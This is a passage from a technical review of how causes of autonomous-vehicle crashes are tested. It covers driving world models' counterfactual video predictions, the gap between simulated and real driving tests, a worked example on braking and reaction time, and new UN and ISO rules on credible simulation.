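Most of these methods need a scene that a simulator can replay. Wang and colleagues' method can also use recorded data from a real car, but it must still rerun the perception software with some outputs replaced. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) proposes diagnosing faults in heavy vehicles from an incident recording alone, without reconstructing the scenario. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also avoids reruns. Its language-model agents look for a component whose recorded output does not fit its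 input, then compare that component's code with its documentation. On real Apollo bugs, the method reached 77.8% accuracy when it could suggest up to five places in the code.

Such methods can examine incidents that can't be simulated, and they can identify a specific piece of code, whereas component replacement identifies only the component. But they infer from the recording that a component caused the failure, without testing whether correct output from it would have prevented the failure. If the incident can be simulated, replacing the suspected component's output would be a quick check before anyone rewrites the code.

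## Predicting alternative outcomes of recorded drives

To rerun a real incident in CARLA, someone has to recreate the road, place the vehicles and decide how each one behaves. A driving world model needs much less preparation. It is a neural network that learns physics and traffic behaviour from driving video, so nobody has to program them. Given a camera image or short clip and a path for the ego vehicle, it generates video of what the camera would record next. It can therefore start from a real scene and generate video for a path the car never took.

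### What developers claim

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a world model that generates both camera and lidar data. Waymo says its engineers can use it to simulate "what if" events, for example to test whether a car that yielded could safely have driven more confidently. Its demonstrations show a recorded drive on the original route and on a completely new one. NVIDIA says its OmniDreams model can show a right turn at an intersection where the recorded vehicle went straight. *Vista* (2024) introduced a publicly released model and proposed using its predictions to evaluate actions. Zhang and colleagues quote Vista's developers as claiming a "counterfactual reasoning ability".

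Developers use "counterfactual" for different things. One of NVIDIA's examples shows the same scene at night and in snow. This is a new test scenario, and it can be useful even if the traffic differs from the original drive. Waymo's question about yielding concerns one past drive, so the answer depends on what the other road users were about to do. Waymo did not say whether those road users follow the recording in these reruns, respond to the new route, or do whatever the model predicts. It also did not report how often the predicted outcomes are correct.

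### Why the red car disappears

In the earlier example of the red car in a side street, the car emerges just after the ego vehicle's action changes. Let H be the video up to that change, F⁺ the rest of the recording, a′ the new action and Y the video that follows. Let w be the state of the world, including everything that determines what the other road users do next. Zhang and colleagues call the usual method direct prediction, because it uses only the history and the new action:

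P(Y | H, a′) = Σ P(Y | w, a′) × P(w | H)

A counterfactual prediction also uses the rest of the recording:

P(Y under a′ | H, F⁺) = Σ P(Y | w, a′) × P(w | H, F⁺)

Both formulas sum over all possible worlds, and the first factor, what would happen in a given world, is the same in both. They differ only in the probability of each world, and updating those probabilities with F⁺ is the abduction step.

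Suppose a car emerges in one out of ten approaches that look like this one. Direct prediction then gives a 10% probability that a car is about to emerge, so even a perfect model of traffic would leave the car out nine times in ten. Counterfactual prediction raises that probability to 100%, because the recording shows that a car did emerge.

Direct prediction may not even answer the simpler question of what usually happens if the car accelerates. Zhang and colleagues note that it does so only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what the history contains. Human drivers tend to accelerate when the road is clear, and they may notice things that the camera missed. A model trained on their drives could learn to associate acceleration with clear roads, and then predict a clear road whenever the chosen action is to accelerate. The same kind of confounding distorted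 the effect of following distance.

### Three runs of each scene

To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in CARLA and ran each one three times:

- **As driven:** the ego vehicle follows its original path and the event occurs.
- **Changed action:** the ego vehicle accelerates, slows down or stops, and the event still occurs. This video is the correct answer.
- **Changed action without the event:** the ego vehicle makes the same change, but the other vehicle does not make its move before the video ends.

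The event is a car emerging from a side street in 60 cases, a vehicle cutting in ahead in 45, and a vehicle ahead braking in 81. Each video lasts 2.5 seconds. The first 1.5 seconds are the shared history, and the models have to predict the last second.

The ego vehicle changes speed abruptly. From the first predicted frame, it covers 1.6 times, 0.4 times or none of the distance it covered in the original run. Stopping from 10 m/s between two frames would require braking at about 100 m/s², more than ten times as hard as a real car can brake. Models trained on real driving have no such stops in their training data, so some of their errors in these cases may not be caused by the missing evidence.

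### The recovered-fraction score

The main score measures whether a predicted video looks more like the correct answer or the version without the event. An image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of numbers, and the similarity between two frames is 1 if their lists match exactly. The score is:

recovered fraction = (similarity to correct video − similarity to event-free video + d) ÷ 2d

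Here d is 1 minus the similarity between the two reference videos. If that similarity is 0.90, d is 0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.80 to the correct video and 0.84 to the event-free one then scores (−0.04 + 0.10) ÷ 0.20, or 0.30. The correct video scores 1, and the event-free video scores 0.

The name is somewhat misleading, because a prediction equally similar to both references scores 0.5, and so could a video of something unrelated. A score of 0.38 therefore means only that the model's videos were on average closer to the event-free version, not that the model showed the event in 38% of cases. Zhang and colleagues also report LPIPS, which measures visual difference by comparing each part of the image with the correct video. Lower values are better.

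### Carrying evidence over from the recording

Zhang and colleagues compared direct prediction with a method that uses the rest of the recording and requires no retraining:

1. A depth-estimation network estimates how far away each pixel is, which turns the recorded frames into coloured points in space.
2. The method calculates how those points would look from the ego vehicle's new position at the same moment.
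3. The world model fills in the areas that the recording did not show.
4. The method restores any carried-over pixels that the world model blurred, and blends the edges.

They tested it with two models, Vista and DrivingWorld. The table gives the recovered fractions for direct prediction and for the method that uses evidence from the recording.

| Event | Vista, direct → with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct → with evidence |
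|---|---|---|
| Car emerges from side street | 0.29 → 0.75 | 0.25 → 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.37 → 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 → 0.70 | 0.31 → 0.67 |

LPIPS also improved, from 0.423 to 0.169 for Vista and from 0.291 to 0.211 for DrivingWorld. Vista's overall score stayed between 0.377 and 0.388 in five runs with different random seeds, so chance does not explain the low direct scores.

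The results across events fit the formulas. The side-street cases are the clearest test because the event first becomes visible after the history ends, and they have the lowest direct scores and the largest gains. In the braking cases, the vehicle ahead is already in view. If the ego vehicle accelerates, the vehicle ahead looks larger whether or not it brakes, so the two reference videos are hard to tell apart.

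The world model contributed little to recovering the event. The first two steps alone, with direct prediction filling the gaps, already scored 0.68 for Vista and 0.67 for DrivingWorld, and the later steps mainly produced cleaner images. The method also suits this benchmark unusually well, because it assumes that the other vehicles move exactly as they did in the recording, which the benchmark's scripts ensure. Zhang and colleagues present the method as a check on their diagnosis and hope that others will develop better ones.

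### Evidence from the wrong episode

Zhang and colleagues checked whether pasting in any extra pixels would raise the score, since the results would then mean little. They used a simpler version of the method, which carries over one frame at a time, and gave it evidence from the wrong moment and from a different episode.

| Source of evidence | Recovered fraction, Vista / DrivingWorld | LPIPS, Vista / DrivingWorld |
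|---|---|---|
| Same episode and moment | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.225 / 0.261 |
| Same episode, half a second earlier | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.276 / 0.323 |
| Last frame of the history | 0.35 / 0.36 | 0.229 / 0.290 |
| Different episode | 0.62 / 0.64 | 0.564 / 0.556 |
| None (direct prediction) | 0.38 / 0.31 | 0.419 / 0.291 |

Evidence from a different episode with the same type of event and the same change of action scored almost as high as evidence from the right episode. The recovered fraction can therefore show that a prediction contains the right kind of event, but not that it contains the event from this particular drive. LPIPS did increase with the substitution, but much of that increase may come from buildings and road markings in the wrong places, since the whole frame came from the other episode.

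Neither score measures how far the red car is from its correct position, although an error of one metre could change whether there is a collision. CARLA records every vehicle's position, so a future benchmark could measure this error in metres.

### One second of scripted traffic

Zhang and colleagues argue that scripted traffic is reasonable for a one-second prediction, because drivers take about a second to react. Over longer periods, carrying over evidence from the recording would preserve behaviour that should have changed. Their example is a pedestrian who would have stopped if the ego vehicle had slowed, but who keeps walking in the prediction because that is what happened in the recording.

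One second is too short to answer many questions about crashes. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds to stop, and other drivers could also brake or swerve in that time.

Both world models also worked with CARLA's rendered images, which look different from the video they were trained on. This mismatch may have lowered their direct scores. It doesn't affect the argument from the formulas, but it leaves the size of the gap on real video uncertain. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test with a model trained on CARLA images.

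### Crashes that the models do not predict

With real video, researchers can at least check whether a model predicts what did happen. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) used recordings of 100 real accidents. Each model received one image from shortly before the collision and the path the ego vehicle then took. When the image came from half a second before impact, Vista predicted the collision in 9% of scenes and another model, GEM, in 12%.

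In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the models' videos showed no crash because either the ego vehicle left its assigned path, often by slowing or stopping, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. In other scenes, the other vehicle changed its motion or vanished. When the ego vehicle leaves its assigned path, the model has not carried out the intervention, so its video is not a prediction of the intervention's outcome.

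The study attributes these errors to the training data, in which almost every dangerous situation ends safely. A new model that was also trained on accident video predicted 86% of the collisions. It wrongly predicted a collision in 8% of safe clips from the same accident dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. *StressDream* (2026) similarly found that a model without collision training could not plausibly generate a collision even when steered towards one.

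The comparison somewhat disadvantages Vista and GEM. A single image does not show whether the car ahead is moving, so guessing that it will keep pace is reasonable. The new model started from the same image but had trained on 6,194 crash clips and 1,745 safe clips from that dataset. The safe clips came from the earliest part of the accident videos, when the vehicles were probably further apart, so the model may partly have learned to predict a crash when vehicles are close. Near misses would be a harder test because they look just as dangerous but end safely.

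In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the researchers used the models' predictions to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking at all 30 decision points, but Vista's did so at only 30% of them. The researchers counted the human safety driver's action as the correct choice, since nobody observed what would have happened if the van had kept going.

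### Supplying the recorded traffic

OmniDreams can keep the red car because it receives more information. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the model's inputs include a road map and the paths of other road users, which can come from a real recording. If the red car's path is among them, the model draws the car at the right time.

*CausalDrive* objects that traffic supplied this way does not react to the ego vehicle. In *BirdDreams*, Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an ego vehicle that drives on at an intersection instead of yielding, which might make a crossing vehicle slow down. Waymo's question about yielding depends on this kind of response.

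BirdDreams predicts the camera video together with a simple top-down view of where each vehicle is. In its videos, a following car can slow down after the ego vehicle cuts in. But the model starts from a single image, so it has no information about a red car that appears later in the recording.

Seo and colleagues describe Wayve's GAIA-4 as combining the two approaches by letting some road users respond while the rest of the scene follows the recording. A fuller solution would infer each driver's intentions from the whole recording, much as SimCARS infers what a driver values, and then let every driver respond to the changed action.

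### Testing an explanation based on predicted video

Suppose a self-driving car collided with a red car on a real drive, and an investigator uses a world model to test whether braking would have prevented the collision. If the model leaves out the red car, or rarely predicts collisions at all, its video will show a safe drive when the self-driving car brakes. But it might also show a safe drive when the car accelerates or steers left. Almost any alternative would then pass the but-for test, so the result for braking would not show that the car crashed because it did not brake.

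A simple check is to have the model generate a video using the action the car actually took. If the crash is missing from that video too, its absence from the braking video is no evidence that braking would have helped. Vista would have failed this check in 91 of the 100 accident scenes. Passing the check would not be enough to trust the braking video, because a model might predict the crash whatever the car did.

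Keeping predictions separate from the answers used to score them also helps. Khanzada and colleagues point out that when a world model generates the futures used to compare actions, a wrong conclusion may come from the generated video or from its evaluation. BranchDrive's stored CARLA runs avoid this problem because no model under test produced them.

In a test by NVIDIA, OmniDreams ranked four driving models in the same order as a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes, based on averages over 501 scenes. This supports using OmniDreams to compare driving software, but both simulators used the same traffic and physics and differed only in the images they produced. The averages also do not show how often the two simulators agreed about an individual scene, which someone investigating a particular crash would need to know.

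## Applying simulator results to real vehicles

Suppose a self-driving car swerves around a parked van and hits a barrier. An engineer rebuilds the scene in CARLA and removes the van, and the simulated car doesn't crash. This shows that the van affected the outcome in the simulator. To conclude that the van caused the real crash, the engineer also has to assume that the simulated car crashed for the same reasons as the real one, and that the real car would have driven as the simulated one did without the van.

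### What has to match

The simulator has to be accurate about the driving software, what the sensors report, how the vehicle moves, how other people respond, and unrecorded conditions such as road grip. Not every error matters. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, note that more realistic images may leave a car's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test in which the car barely stops in time.

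In a review of 235 studies of the "reality gap", the difference between simulated and real driving tests, CARLA was the most common simulator, with 45 studies. More than half of the studies (132) compared simulated results directly with real ones, but most measured only one kind of difference, such as how closely simulated images resemble real ones. Only three covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. Even these may not show whether an error in the sensor data changed how the car drove, and whether that changed the outcome.

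The driving software is the easiest part to match, because engineers can run the same program in the simulator and the vehicle. Its timing may still differ, because the car and the laboratory use different computers. Only two of the 235 studies tried to reduce the difference by modelling the hardware's timing.

### One model car in four kinds of test

For sensors and vehicle dynamics, the best evidence comes from running the same driving software in simulation and on a real track. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) did this with a small model car on indoor tracks in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*. One driving system was a neural network that was trained on real camera images and steers directly from camera input. The other detects obstacles with a lidar and plans a path around them.

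Besides fully real and fully simulated tests, the study included two setups that combined real and simulated elements. In one, the real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects inserted. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting an obstacle.

| System and course | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
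|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Lidar, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29, but the two never failed on the same course with the same driving system. Comparing only the totals could therefore make the simulator seem fairly accurate, even though it reproduced none of the real failures.

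To find out why the lidar system failed on the hard course, the researchers gave its planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, which shows that perception errors had caused the failures. An engineer working only in the simulator could not have found this cause, because the simulated car never failed there. Replacing its perception with a perfect substitute, as Wan and colleagues' tool does, would therefore not have changed the outcome.

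The simulated car also turned more tightly than the real one. With the same commands, its turning radius averaged about 0.98 m in either direction, while the real car's was 1.79 m to the left and 1.14 m to the right. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns. The steering error seems to have mattered less than the perception error, since the simulated and real paths differed by only 0.25 m when the car had exact obstacle positions. The controller probably corrected most of the steering error as the car drove.

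These tests were small, and eight runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as about 31%. But if the simulated car failed half the time, as the real one did, the chance of eight successes in a row would be only 1 in 256. A bigger limitation is that the model car drove indoors with no other traffic, so the results cannot show how large each error would be for a full-size car on a road.

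### Other drivers' responses

In the 2026 review, 50 of the 235 studies dealt with the realism of simulated traffic, second only to the 56 on camera perception. Researchers often calibrate simulated traffic against recordings, which shows that the simulated drivers behave realistically in situations that occurred, but not how a real driver would have responded if the car in front had acted differently. Only one of the studies measured how people drove in both a real vehicle and a virtual one.

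The same problem affects methods that start from real recordings. Howard and colleagues' SimCARS uses real vehicle tracks, but its simulated responses depend on an assumed vehicle model and list of motives. Khanzada and colleagues likewise warn against treating BranchDrive's CARLA runs as evidence of exact real-world causal effects.

### A correct prediction with the wrong cause

An unrecorded condition can cause a mistake that is hard to notice, because the simulator may still reproduce the drive perfectly. In the two-car example, the follower was 30 m behind the leader at 20 m/s, reacted after 1.3 seconds and stopped with 4 m to spare. Suppose the road was damp and both cars braked at 6 m/s². The recording shows how the leader braked, but it shows only where the follower stopped, not how it braked. The simulator assumes the follower braked at 7 m/s².

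When the two cars can brake at different rates, the formula becomes:

final gap = initial gap + leader's braking distance − 20 × reaction delay − follower's braking distance

Braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. That gives 33.3 m for the leader and 28.6 m for the simulated follower. To match the recorded gap of 4 m, the simulator has to solve

30 + 33.3 − 20 × delay − 28.6 = 4

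which gives a delay of 1.54 seconds instead of 1.3. The simulated driver reacts too late and then brakes too hard, and the two errors cancel exactly.

They still cancel if the initial gap changes. With a 20 m gap, the simulator correctly predicts that the follower needs 6 m more road. The simulator therefore matches the recording and correctly predicts both the alternative outcome and that the shorter gap is enough to cause a crash.

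Suppose an investigator asks whether a faster reaction would have prevented the crash from 20 m. The simulator predicts that if the driver had reacted in 1.1 seconds, the car would have stopped with 2.8 m to spare. On the real road, it would still have needed another 2 m to stop. Relying on the simulator, the investigator would blame the driver's slow reaction and overlook the damp road.

Neither rerunning the original drive nor a real test from 20 m would reveal the mistake, but a test at another speed might. At 30 m/s and an initial gap of 30 m, the real car would need 9 m more road than it had, and the simulated car only 5.4 m more. A recording of when the follower's brake lights came on would be the simplest solution, because it would give the delay directly.

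### Estimates that hold inside a simulator

Researchers in social computing, the study of how people interact through technology, face the same problem with simulated online communities. *From Plausible to Causal* (Goyal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) discusses simulations in which language models play the members of a forum, so moderators can test a policy before using it on real people. The paper calls the results "simulator-conditional causal estimates" because each one is valid for the simulated community and applies to a real one only as far as the simulator is accurate.

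One such estimate is the probability of necessity. Among cases where the suspected cause was present and the outcome occurred, this is the share in which the outcome would not have occurred without the cause:

probability of necessity = 1 − (outcome rate without the cause ÷ outcome rate with the cause)

The formula is exact if the cause is assigned independently of everything else that affects the outcome and doesn't produce the outcome in some cases while preventing it in others. In an invented example, 30% of discussions turn into severe harassment without an automated reply to the first rude message, and 8% do with one. The probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.30, or 73%, so 73% of the discussions that turned into severe harassment without a reply would not have done so with one.

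In the two-car model, the probability that the shorter distance was necessary for a crash depends on the range of driver delays the simulator assumes. With delays between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, half of the drivers crash from 20 m and none from 30 m, so the probability is 100%. If real drivers' delays ranged from 0.5 to 2 seconds, two-thirds would crash from 20 m and one-third from 30 m, and the probability would be only 50%. Running the original simulator more times would still give 100%, because it never simulates delays longer than 1.5 seconds.

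Goyal and colleagues propose that a simulator is good enough if its outcome rates with and without an intervention are close to the real ones. This needs checking separately for each intervention. In the damp-road example, the simulator is accurate about the effect of following distance but wrong about the effect of reaction time, even though it uses the same equations for both.

### Simulated and reported collisions in California

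Some studies judge a simulator by whether its crashes look like real ones. *Synthetic vs. Real* (Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi) compared 1,049 simulated collisions with 282 real collisions that companies testing self-driving cars had reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The simulated collisions came from DeepScenario, a public dataset produced by a program that searched for dangerous situations for Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, on a map of San Francisco.

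| Collisions | Simulated | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| In rain | 49.2% | 5.0% |
| In the dark, with street lights | 49.6% | 32.6% |
| Rear-end | 41.4% | 63.5% |
| Sideswipe | 34.6% | 17.4% |
| With a pedestrian | 10.1% | 0.4% |

DeepScenario used rain and clear weather equally often by design. Nearly half of the collisions happened in each, so rain seems to have had little effect on the simulated car. Apollo may have coped well with rain, or the simulator may not have represented its effects properly, as in Neurohr's CARLA tests. The search program also complicates the comparison, because it searched for collisions in both kinds of weather.

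The real figures do not show the effect of rain either. It rained on about 19% of days in San Francisco in 2023, but companies may have tested less in bad weather, and the reports do not include the distance driven in each condition. Song and colleagues therefore draw no causal conclusion and ask companies to publish more about how they arrange their tests.

Compared on one attribute at a time, the simulated collisions resembled real ones in weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and type of collision. This resemblance helps in choosing realistic tests but provides little evidence about causes, because none of these attributes describes the cars' speed or why the software failed to avoid the collision. DeepScenario's lead author also told the researchers about visible faults in the simulator, such as vehicles being thrown into the air after a collision.

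A simulator that produces scenarios in the wrong proportions, such as too many rainy crashes, can still be used to explain a single crash. But the wrong proportions can distort an average effect, if rain changes the size of that effect, and the correlations that CEMA computes across simulated futures.

### When the simulator can be exact

A simulator does not need realistic physics or traffic to show what a planner does with a given input. A plan change measured on the same version of the software is a fact about that software, even if CARLA models tyre grip incorrectly.

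The researchers in the attention study ran PlanT 2.0 itself, so the findings are about the real program. The percentages could still differ on real roads, because they depend on which scenes the simulator produced.

Rerunning a planner on altered input works as a test only if the planner is in the same state as in the original run. A planner that remembers earlier frames needs the same memory, and one whose output depends on timing needs the same timing. The altered input must also be something the planner could have received. Deleting a van from a list of objects is easy, but erasing it from a camera image means inventing whatever was behind it.

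A simulator may also give the planner better information than it would get in a real car. In the model-car tests, the lidar system's planner avoided all obstacles when it was given their exact positions, but it did not receive exact positions on the track. A study that used only perfect inputs would therefore have found nothing wrong.

Counterfactual results are no longer exact once the altered plan changes how the car moves. From then on, the sensors would have recorded different data, which only a simulator or another model can supply. For example, whether the car in Santa Monica would have hit the girl if it had been driving at 15 mph also depends on the brakes, the road and whether she would have run out at the same moment.

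### Checking an explanation beyond the simulator

Song and colleagues recommend using several simulators and investigating any disagreement between them. But two simulators that both set braking at 7 m/s² will give the same inferred delay, 1.54 seconds, whether or not the real vehicle brakes at that rate. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise found that the reported benefits of combining simulators do not show that results on which simulators agree will also match real tests.

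Calibration against recordings can correct such assumptions if the recordings are detailed enough. A complete record of the follower's speed would show both when it began to brake and how hard it braked. An engineer cannot work out both from the stopping position alone, however many simulations they run. Recordings also cover only what happened, so a simulator fitted to them may go wrong as soon as the car does something else, as the model car did when it turned left.

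When the data cannot determine a value, the engineer can try a range of plausible ones, but must first refit the simulator to the recorded gap of 4 m for each. The table shows this for the follower's braking.

| Assumed braking | Inferred delay | Final gap, following at 20 m | Same, reacting in 1.1 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 1.30 s | −6 m | −2.0 m |
| 7 m/s² | 1.54 s | −6 m | 2.8 m |
| 8 m/s² | 1.72 s | −6 m | 6.3 m |

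The simulator predicts a crash from 20 m at every braking value in the table, so that prediction does not depend on knowing how well the car braked. The effect of a faster reaction does depend on it, and remains unresolved until the engineer measures the car's braking. Repeating the simulation with one fixed braking value would not help, because it would reduce random variation between runs without correcting a wrong value.

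The range of values tested has to include the true value, and the model has to include the relevant variable. If the engineer tried only braking rates of 7 to 9 m/s², every result would wrongly show that the faster reaction prevented the crash. Varying the reaction delay and the braking would not show the effect of a driver becoming more alert when following closely, unless the model included that effect.

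Staged trials on a track can test the intervention directly. A researcher could run a real car many times with and without a dummy van in its path, and compare the difference in the car's behavior with the simulator's prediction. Mixed reality could make this safer and more exact, since a virtual van can be removed between runs without anyone touching the track. In the model-car tests, mixed reality reproduced the number of failures on every course, though some lane departures happened at slightly different places.

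A trial with real vehicles cannot repeat the original episode. It happens at a different time, perhaps with a different driver, and a driver who expects the car in front to brake may react sooner. The trial can support the general claim that a similar van makes a similar car swerve, but applying that claim to one past crash requires evidence that the conditions were the same.

Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest publishing sets of paired simulated and real tests that report failures found only in reality and those found only in simulation. To test causal explanations, each pair would need a second pair with the suspected cause removed, so that researchers could compare the size of the effect as well as the outcome. Tests that the car only just passes or fails would be especially informative, because small errors are most likely to change their results.

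### Rules on credible simulation

Regulators have started to require evidence that simulators are fit for purpose. On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, which take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that manufacturers must combine virtual, track and real-world tests and show that the test environments are credible and fit for purpose.

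The rules allow different ways of demonstrating this. In November 2026, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 34506, the first international standard for qualifying virtual test environments for automated vehicles. It assesses how well the simulator performs, how its developers built it and how people use it. Manufacturers can submit the results as part of their evidence for Regulation No. 185, but they must still meet the regulation's own requirements.

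GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal, dated 10 June 2026, to amend the global text so that manufacturers must document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. According to the 2026 review, UN guidelines already recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the conditions compared. The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles also require an evaluation of any simulator used in testing, according to Song and colleagues.

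Regulators are also considering virtual testing for other vehicle rules, where the technical standards are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* summarises a May 2026 workshop whose participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility.

These requirements are meant to show that a vehicle is safe, and a simulator that meets them may be unable to explain a particular crash. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, allows simulations to assume perfect perception in part of its virtual testing and combines them with physical checks. That assumption may be reasonable for assessing how a car responds to an obstacle it has detected, but the same simulator could not explain a crash in which the car failed to detect the obstacle. Similarly, the simulator in the damp-road example would pass a credibility test based on stopping positions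 at 20 m/s but would still attribute the road's effect to the driver.
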